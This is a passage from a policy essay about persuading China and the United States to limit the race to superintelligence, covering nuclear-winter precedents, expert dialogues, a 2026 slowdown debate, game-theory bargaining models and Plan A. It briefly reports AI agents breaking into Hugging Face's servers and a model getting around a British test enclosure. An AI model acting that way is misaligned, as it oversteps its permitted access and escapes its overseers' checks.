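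Scientists had a more visible success in 1986. The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons the year before and invited the United States to do the same, but American officials doubted that anyone could verify the halt. The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov worked with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to bring in American seismologists to monitor it. The group quickly raised $1 million from foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), an insider's account. In July Velikhov held an international scientists' conference in Moscow, including a session with Mikhail Gorbachev, to show Soviet leaders that the world was paying attention. The scientists had access, trust and a cheap, practical proposal, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

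### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study of how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In their main scenario, smoke from burning cities blocked over 95% of sunlight across much of the northern hemisphere for more than a week, and temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months. If this was right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit might still starve. The study is therefore the closest precedent for warnings that the winner of a race to superintelligence could also lose everything.

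Soviet scientists soon published similar results. According to *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), a notice from the Saudi university KAUST about one of these scientists, the matching results helped persuade both Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war. The timing counts against the claim about Reagan, who had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

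In the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), American intelligence analysts reported that Soviet leaders knew about the research and that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had apparently been briefed on it. The analysts didn't expect it to change Soviet nuclear policy. Soviet scientists had taken their ideas, data and models almost entirely from the United States, and they privately admitted large uncertainties that they didn't mention in public. The Soviet government was using the subject mainly to convince people in the West that American weapons were the problem.

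Two of the analysts' reasons apply directly to AI. Soviet leaders saw no sign that the nuclear winter research had affected American weapons programmes, so they had little reason to change their own. Taking the research seriously would also have meant giving up their strategy, which depended on massive strikes. The analysts therefore expected Soviet officials to demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which scientists probably couldn't provide. A government that had built its economic plans on AI might hold evidence about loss of control to the same standard.

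The analysts admitted that they didn't know what Soviet leaders thought privately, and they finished their work three months before Gorbachev came to power. He called for the abolition of nuclear weapons in his first speech as leader. In *If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons*, Mohr and Schepp (2015) asked him whether he had meant it, and he answered that the talk about disarmament had gone on far too long. In a 2000 interview, he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. Leaders like to present their decisions as responses to science, so this is weaker evidence than a document from the time. But he could easily have left the models out, so it would be a mistake to ignore what he said.

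Historians have often dismissed the warnings of nuclear winter as a political campaign, though some now think they affected debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Historians can show that the warnings reached the Soviet leadership and that Gorbachev later welcomed them, but they cannot separate their influence from the economic strain of the arms race, the Chernobyl disaster or Gorbachev's character. Even the scientists' exchanges took place amid suspicion. The leading Soviet modeller, Vladimir Aleksandrov, vanished in Spain in 1985 after giving a talk on the subject. Colleagues told the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, that nobody has found out what happened to him.

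The analysts also suggested watching whether Soviet officials began to stockpile a year's worth of food, which might be an early sign that they believed the warning. With superintelligence, a comparable sign would be preparations that earn China no credit abroad, such as secret plans for shutting down its own data centres in an emergency.

### Who carries the warning to Beijing now

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash most closely. Since 2023 they have brought together Western scientists such as Bengio and Hinton and Chinese ones such as Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval or take actions to increase its own power. Six months later the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its first safety framework, which included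 a scenario in which AI copies itself and seeks power. Nobody has shown that the drafters took these ideas from the dialogues, and the ideas had been common in the research literature for years.

The Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue is older and closer to government. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the work from the Chinese side. The two institutions have produced three reports on terminology, which matters because officials can't negotiate about loss of control if the two sides mean different things by it.

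Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that Track 2 talks between Chinese and American experts have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. She also worries that as AI systems become harder to understand, a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Governments are easier to convince of this danger than of extinction, because their defence ministries already worry about misreading an enemy.

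Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests building on an existing agreement. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Sun would like other nuclear powers to accept the same principle, and he thinks experts could begin to discuss which other strategic weapons it should cover. He considers verification and mutual openness about strategic weapons out of reach for now. Like the Pugwash scientists, these experts seem to make the most progress with proposals their governments already partly want.

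A dialogue can also select people who already agree with each other, so what Chinese scientists say at home matters more. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

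Most such statements are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms and for Chinese audiences, which counts against some foreign sceptics' suspicion that they are for show. A better reason for caution is that the scientists propose mild remedies. Huang later said that the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield rather than to blunt the spear, and his academy has produced little safety research. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. China's leaders have therefore heard from people they trust that advanced AI is dangerous, but much less often that they should stop building it.

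### The slowdown call of September 2026

In early September, three researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. Another, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates a September 10 Global Times report on the three researchers. The nationalist, Party-controlled tabloid called their concerns chilling and seems to have reported them straightforwardly.

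Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. This time the Global Times responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

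The two warnings were similar, but Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counts 12 mentions of China and quotes his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

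Amodei's position is coherent. He accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, and a company with a larger lead can slow down without being overtaken. But a reader in Beijing would see a plan in which China falls behind before it gets a say. Even a reader who fully accepted the warnings about loss of control would have good reason to oppose it.

Chinese commentators mostly attacked the motive behind the proposal to slow AI development and did not dispute the danger. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish news agency, reports in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026) that the Global Times editorial itself warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, objected to fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition. Chen Qingrui (2026) wrote in the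 Global Times, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks, which is very close to what American advocates of a pause believe.

The American government made the warning even less convincing. Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium for the same reason. Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The experts were wrong to see a single plan, since Trump and Amodei plainly disagree. But Chinese leaders were in the same position as Soviet leaders in 1984, who heard American scientists describe a catastrophe and saw no change in the American government's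 actions.

### What would make a warning credible

A warning is easy to discount when the person giving it gives up nothing and would profit if others believed it. Scholars of bargaining therefore look for costly signals, acts that someone bluffing would be unwilling to take. Supporting chip controls is not a costly signal for Anthropic, because Nvidia and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost and Anthropic would gain from weaker competition. Coxon's resignation is a costly signal, though one engineer's career is small compared with two national AI programmes.

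A Chinese critic has unintentionally supplied a list of better signals. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) dismissed the September appeals because the companies were still accelerating in computing power, new models, preparations to sell shares and influence over the rules. Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares in November, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. A company that wanted Beijing to believe its warnings could do the opposite on any of these points. It could hold back a finished model for six months, or cancel an order for chips, and let outsiders confirm it. It could support a law that bound American companies whatever China did. It could also publish its warnings without asking for anything that would weaken China.

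A company that held back as a warning might lose customers to rivals, and Chinese commentators could claim that it had run into technical trouble. Such a sacrifice would also prove only that the people making it believe the warning, not that the warning is correct. The most convincing signal would probably come from the American government, because only it could slow all the American companies at once. That would be expensive, and if Beijing did nothing in return, much of the money lost would achieve only a delay.

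### Incidents as evidence

An accident can persuade people who have ignored arguments for years. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed on a convention that requires countries to report such accidents quickly to other countries. Gorbachev later wrote that the disaster had opened his eyes like nothing else. The accident had happened in his own country, it could be detected from abroad, and the remedy required little of governments.

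The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 heightened fears in the United States among AI leaders who already worried about catastrophe, according to the New York Times report that Cowhig reproduces. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to slow AI development through regulation. In August, more than 100 technology companies promised to give hospitals and infrastructure operators their best models to help them prepare for AI-powered attacks.

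These responses to similar fears differ, and people in China drew yet another conclusion. The writer on *Qiushi*'s website treated the break-in as proof that America leaves too much to the market. An incident shows that something went wrong, but each side explains the cause in terms of what it already believes, and it's easy to blame a rival when the system is theirs.

In August, Kimi K3, a Chinese company's model, got around a British test enclosure. Beijing should find this case harder to explain away, because it shows that Chinese developers face the problem too. But British officials ran the test, and the incident was far less dramatic than an intrusion into another company's servers and did no comparable damage. In the autumn, Eric Xu of Huawei was still wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to have such problems. A Chinese laboratory that reproduced the result and reported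 it to its own regulator would probably persuade more people in China than any foreign agency could.

Small incidents can also reassure people. If engineers fix each fault and nothing terrible follows, officials may conclude that the system works, just as decades without a nuclear war have made deterrence look permanent. A larger incident would be more convincing evidence of the danger, but nobody can responsibly arrange one, and relying on one is risky because it may be too large to recover from. Governments can agree in advance on how to investigate incidents together, so that they at least argue about the same facts when one happens.

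### Could a warning start the race?

Telling a government that superintelligence could outthink its armies and transform its economy also gives it a reason to want superintelligence. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum explaining that a uranium bomb was possible and that its blast would destroy life over a wide area. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the British government set up a committee in direct response, and ministers made the bomb a high priority after the committee reported in the summer of 1941. Frisch and Peierls feared that Germany would get there first and recommended building a bomb, so they were not asking for restraint, but the case shows how quickly officials can respond to a description of a terrible weapon by starting a programme to make it.

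Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry about American talk of an AI race. They also observe that a government that considers superintelligence a fantasy is less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A warning could therefore be worse than none if it convinced leaders that the technology was powerful but not that it was uncontrollable.

One reply is that the potential benefits of AGI are already widely known. DeepSeek and Moonshot have announced that they want to build it, and American politicians talk constantly about winning the AI race. Chinese leaders would learn little about those benefits from another warning, but they might learn something about the risk. This was less true ten years ago, when a campaign to alert governments might have given them the idea of pursuing AGI.

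Another reply is that atomic bombs did what their owners wanted and a superintelligence might not, which is the most important difference between them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gets no weapon and may be the first to suffer. People who warn governments can emphasise this by saying less about how much power the technology would bring and more about cases in which developers failed to control far weaker models. The Party's intolerance of rival centres of power gives this argument a better chance in Beijing than it might have elsewhere.

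Warnings will still fail with a government that trusts its own engineers. Chinese officials can accept that American companies are careless and conclude that Chinese companies, under firmer supervision, would build superintelligence safely. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even where other forms of cooperation fail. It would improve the chances that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. It could also let Chinese engineers find out for themselves how hard that is, and their leaders are more likely to believe them than Amodei. The risk is that researchers make enough progress to give both governments the confidence to go ahead with superintelligence.

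## What a bargain would have to offer

How much a government must fear superintelligence before it signs an agreement depends on what the agreement offers. A government convinced of the danger may still refuse because the terms are bad or because it expects the other side to cheat, while one that only half believes in the danger may sign if the terms are good.

### An illustration with invented numbers

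Suppose two countries can either race to build superintelligence or agree not to build it. Each has an even chance of winning the race, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the winner loses control of the superintelligence, the catastrophe is worth −100 to both. The agreement is worth 40 to each, because they stay safe and keep ordinary AI but give up the chance of winning. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter, and real governments would argue about all of them.

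Let d be the probability of catastrophe. A race that avoids catastrophe is worth 50 on average, so racing is worth 50(1 − d) − 100d, or 50 − 150d. This is less than the 40 from signing once d exceeds about 7%. Bengio's estimate of 20% and Amodei's of 10 to 25% would both make signing the better choice.

Keeping the agreement is harder. A country that secretly builds superintelligence while the other complies is certain to win, so cheating is worth 100(1 − d) − 100d, or 100 − 200d. If nobody is checking, complying is worth more than cheating only when d is above 30%.

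| What the two countries do | Value at d = 10% | Value at d = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 40 | 40 |
| Both race | 35 | −2.5 |
| One cheats (value to the cheat) | 80 | 30 |
| One cheats (value to the honest side) | −10 | −35 |

At a risk of 10%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer the agreement to the race, but each does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so they end up racing. At 35%, they are in a trust dilemma, where each wants to comply if it expects the other to comply, and to race otherwise.

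Monitoring can turn the first situation into the second. Suppose the others punish a country caught cheating, leaving it with −20. At a risk of 10%, undetected cheating is worth 80, and a detection chance above 40% is enough to remove the temptation. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss more than half of it. But the detection chance needed depends heavily on the punishment. If getting caught only returns the country to an open race, worth 35, the chance has to be about 89%.

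The thresholds also depend on how bad a catastrophe is. A value of −100 means extinction is only as bad as victory is good, and most people would say it is far worse. At −900, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds 6%, even with no monitoring. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, makes this point against a writer who thought restraint made sense only if the risk was well above 50%. One reader replied that some leaders might value victory enormously too, if they thought superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

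### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster. No team can leave the race or sign an agreement, so the model covers how dangerous a race becomes but not whether countries would stop one.

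Hostility between the teams greatly affects the chance of disaster. In the model, it ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how skilled anyone is, and skill can matter as much as cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then 50% at full hostility and zero at half that level. With five fully hostile teams, the chance is 80%. This is a good argument for sharing the benefits of AI, since a country that would do fairly well out of a rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it.

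Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care in order to stay ahead. This result is about knowing a rival's abilities, not whether it is keeping a promise, but inspectors in a real agreement would probably learn about both.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, presents a model in which countries can choose restraint. It assumes that two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and that exactly one reaches AGI first. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace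 while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than a half, of coming first.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will accelerate, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where 0.5 − x is the extra chance of winning from accelerating, A − B is the gap in value between first and second place, and c is the shared danger. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and accelerating raises the chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating is then 20. If second place were worth 60, the gain would be only 10, and half as much danger would be enough to make restraint stable. Persuasion raises c and bargaining raises B, so a government that is hard to convince of the danger might still accept restraint if second place is worth enough.

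Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version of the game with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off and the normal pace brings large benefits. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less future cooperation to lose. By this reasoning, an agreement would have been easier to keep in 2016 than it would be now.

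The model favors restraint by assuming that the normal pace leads to AGI without any of the shared danger and that both governments view the risk the same way. In a later, more pessimistic RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) allows the two countries to sabotage each other and finds that both will do so in a single round, although cooperation would bring more growth. Adding existential risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

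*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. The paper argues that, even so, a race would defeat its own purpose. A rival that understood the stakes might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow American democracy. The paper concludes that each state would rather hold back, provided the other does too, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

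In Katzke and Futerman's sample numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which helps explain why they think imperfect verification would be good enough. But in these numbers victory is nearly worthless. In the invented example above, at a risk of 35%, a country would have to be about 76% confident that the other was complying to hold back itself. Katzke and Futerman have shown that people who believe in a decisive advantage should be more afraid of racing than they are, but not that a modest amount of trust would be enough.

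### If defeat means subjugation

The example treated losing as disappointing but bearable and gave it a value of 0. But some people in Washington and Beijing fear that the loser would live at the winner's mercy, so suppose losing is worth −100, the same as extinction. An open race is now worth −100d, so an agreement worth 40 is better even if there is no risk of losing control. Cheating on an honest rival is worth the same as before, because the cheat doesn't expect to lose, so the 30% threshold doesn't change.

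Fear of subjugation does make it worse to comply while a rival cheats. At a risk of 35%, a country now has to be about 87% confident that its rival will comply before it should do so itself, up from 76%. The fear therefore makes governments more eager for an agreement but also more nervous about keeping it.

Katzke and Futerman describe how such a government might reason. It thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. It already believes the 10% figure, so further warnings would change its decision only if they persuaded it that the true figure is above 20%. An agreement would change its decision if it reduced the chance of China building a superintelligence to less than 10%.

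Chinese leaders have a similar fear. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Communist Party lost power that year, and Xi has often warned Chinese officials not to let the same happen to them. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Party's rule. They think this is easier under Trump, who prefers deals based on shared interests and cares less than his predecessors about a liberal world order. Such a promise would require little of Washington, but the next president could quickly withdraw it.

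### If one side is ahead

The two countries in the example had an even chance of winning. The United States has far more computing power than China, so suppose instead that its chance is 75%. If losing is again worth 0, racing is worth 75 − 175d to the United States and 25 − 125d to China. At a risk of 10%, those values are 57.5 and 12.5. China would gain a lot from an agreement worth 40 to each country, but the United States would reject it because racing is worth more to it.

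The two could divide the 80 differently. The United States would want more than 57.5 and China more than 12.5, which leaves 10 to bargain over. If Chinese leaders saw no danger, however, they would want at least 25, and the two demands would add up to 82.5, more than the 80 available. Persuading them that the risk was even 3% would make a deal possible. Each percentage point that China adds to its estimate of the risk lowers its minimum share by 1.25. Each point that the United States adds lowers its minimum by 1.75, because it expects to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

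A lopsided deal also needs more policing, because the side with the worse terms has a stronger motive to cheat. If the United States gets 60 and China gets 20, with the same punishment as before, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter the United States from cheating, but deterring China takes a 60% chance.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. Each government either pauses or races, and a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In one of the paper's main cases, with equally capable countries and a winner that takes everything, a government will pause if its rival does, provided it considers a catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It will pause while its rival races only if it considers a catastrophe about nine times as bad.

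If one country has a modest lead, the leader's threshold falls to about 0.4 and the follower's rises to about 2.8. In this model, a pause makes both countries safer but keeps them in the same order, so the follower still expects to lose and must be much more frightened to accept a pause. Roussel and colleagues call the result "subversion", meaning that a responsible leader pauses and the follower uses the time to overtake it.

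Better terms for the loser can replace some of this fear. If second place is worth 30% as much as victory instead of nothing, the threshold for equal rivals falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a pause easier. Their evidence for this is weaker, since it comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has revoked.

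### Plan A's terms

The most detailed attempt to design a bargain is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research group. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls *Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction.

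Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained the terms in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The countries would forbid intelligence explosions but allow steady progress. AI companies would publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries would be able to catch up with the leaders. The parties would arrange for new data centres to be destroyed if the agreement failed, so that nobody could use them to race faster than before. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check on the other countries.

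China would therefore get American research methods and time for its companies to reach the frontier. In return, it would accept the same limits and openness as everyone else. The United States would give up most of its lead in exchange for a smaller risk of losing control of AI systems, or of a few executives or a president commanding an army of them.

Both would also get rich. Kokotajlo expects that even under the slowdown, economies could grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. Governments would then cap growth at one doubling a year, and a citizens' dividend would support the many people without work. If he is right, the invented example sets the value of an agreement too low at 40. If the value were 60, cheating would be the worse choice once the risk rose above 20%, instead of 30%. But the forecast is very speculative, and a government that doubted it would mainly see what it had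 to give up.

Catching up also creates a problem. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, points out that computing power would accumulate throughout the slowdown. A country that broke the agreement and used the forbidden software techniques could gain a large advantage almost immediately. More countries and companies would be able to do this as the 2030s went on. If a lack of computing power would otherwise have prevented fast progress, the agreement could even create a new danger.

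Plan A's remedy is for the United States and China each to put data centres where the other could destroy them. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. American chips would also stop working without regular permission from China. It is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to this, or to see why Mongolia and Canada would want to host data centres that a superpower might attack.

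Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like their plan happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Friedman's objection

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides would accept. Access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier would attract Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring can't solve this, because a government can use it to check the other side's compliance but not to judge whether the agreement is worth having.

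Friedman also objects to Plan A's suggestion that China's leaders will change their position once they appreciate how important superintelligence is. They might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that exposed their research and constrained their army. He also doubts that an American president could deliver the US side of such a bargain. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' complaints, and the Senate has to approve treaties.

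Events in September 2026 support half of his argument. Amodei proposed a slowdown that would have widened the American lead, and Beijing denounced it as a Cold War tactic. Nobody has tested the other half by offering China American algorithms, but Trump has said he wants to stay ahead, which suggests he would oppose such an offer.

Nobody behind Plan A seems to have answered Friedman by name, though Kokotajlo gave part of a reply in an interview. He regards letting other countries catch up as one of the plan's aims, not as a concession to win China's consent. He thinks that American citizens would also suffer if a few companies or one president controlled the most powerful AI, and that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on its makers. Someone who believes both would not think the United States lost much by giving up its lead. But a president would make the decision,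 and one who expected to control the winning system might regard that power as a benefit.

Judging by these invented numbers, Friedman seems right about the present but too pessimistic in general. An American government with a 75% chance of winning that put the risk at 5% would value racing at about 66 and reject equal terms. If it put the risk at 20%, racing would be worth only 40, and any agreement worth more than that would be attractive, even an equal split. Terms that Washington would reject today might look reasonable after a bad accident. Greater fear is a weaker answer to Friedman's point about sovereignty, because a Chinese government that valued independence above everything would put a low value on any agreement involving foreign inspectors.

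Kokotajlo now favours a more gradual approach, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to do the same. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The United States would not have to give China anything valuable at the start, and regulating its own companies would back its warning with a sacrifice, which earlier American warnings lacked. But a president would have to limit American companies before knowing whether China would follow.

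Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would include notifications about large data centres, joint tests for particular dangers, crisis hotlines and perhaps some relief from export controls. These measures seem much easier to agree on than Plan A. But they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may not be time to move on to stronger ones if it arrives soon.

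### Promising to share in advance

A bargain could also let the race continue but change what happens afterwards. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins. For example, a leading country might promise its rivals a share of the wealth and a say in how the technology is used.

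Timing matters because countries are most willing to insure each other against defeat while the winner is still uncertain, as it is now. In the original example, where each country had an even chance of winning, signing was better once the risk exceeded about 7%. If one country's chance rose to 95%, it would accept the same terms only if it thought the risk was above 28%. The United States may already feel too far ahead to want such insurance, though its lead in AI capability is only months.

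The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced technology could leave countries with little to lose by sharing. If AI multiplied the world's wealth a thousandfold, a country with half of it would own 500 times as much as the whole world does today. Fighting for the other half would risk a great deal for a relatively small improvement. This is persuasive about consumption, since few people could find a use for the second half, but less so about military power. Military power is relative, so a country with half of the world's wealth would not be safe if its rival had the only superintelligence.

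The same problem makes a promise to share hard to believe. If superintelligence gives the winner a decisive advantage, nobody can force the winner to share. Suppose a country promises its rival 30% of the value of victory, but the rival sees only a 50% chance that the country will keep its word. The promise is then worth 15% to the rival, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the fear needed for a pause falls only from about 1.6 to 1.2.

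A pledge would be more convincing if the parties put it into effect before anyone had won. They could, for instance, give each other part-ownership of the leading companies or place essential equipment where neither could seize all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent any one group from gaining too much power. That might reassure Europeans or Japanese, but it would leave out China, whose leaders would have no more reason than before to expect a share.

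### Safety without a bargain

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two governments can make progress without exchanging concessions. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also share information about new threats and ways of testing for them, such as checking whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control.

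Some of this information could also make models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The United States has more experience in testing advanced models, and China has four years of practice in registering, testing and regulating AI without slowing its industry much. He thinks officials who discuss these things regularly will learn whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, even if the two sides don't trust each other. Without contact, each side will assume the other is ignoring safety, and will have a reason to ignore it too.

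Sheehan warns against using the talks to trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises of more safety. Safety work takes sustained effort, and he thinks a government that did it only as a favour would do it badly. This is a good objection to bargaining for research or internal testing, because outsiders can't easily tell real effort from paperwork. It applies less to a limit on computing power, which a reluctant government can obey as fully as a willing one, provided others can measure it.

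A Carnegie Endowment article (May 2026) likewise calls a grand bargain to end AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable" and favours narrow talks about extreme risks. It argues that such talks are more likely to succeed than they were a few years ago because China now does more of its own safety work. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's.

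Parallel safety is the easiest of these proposals to start, because neither government has to give up its lead or believe a promise. It could reduce accidents and misuse considerably. It would help much less if the only safe course were to stop development for several years, because a country that stopped alone would still fall behind. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and that governments might then have to adapt quickly.

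Partial success could also make that harder. In the original example, a race with a 10% risk was worth 35 to each country, and an agreement was worth 40. If parallel safety work cut the risk to 5%, the race would be worth 42.5. Both countries would be better off than before, but neither would still want the agreement, so they would race despite a 5% chance of catastrophe. Sheehan could fairly reply that no such agreement is on offer in 2026, so the realistic alternative to a race with a 5% risk is a race with a 10% risk.

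## Economic pressure and negotiating from a lead

Economic pressure means withholding something a government needs until it changes course. The United States already withholds advanced chips that Chinese AI developers badly need, so export controls would be the obvious way to press Beijing over superintelligence. So far, Washington has used them only to slow China's progress.

### What the controls withhold

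The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading AI models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Much of this supply chain is abroad, but Washington can still restrict it because the United States claims legal authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, barred sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the much stronger H200 and began deciding them case by case (Federal Register, 2026).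 Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that official documents show the administration has approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

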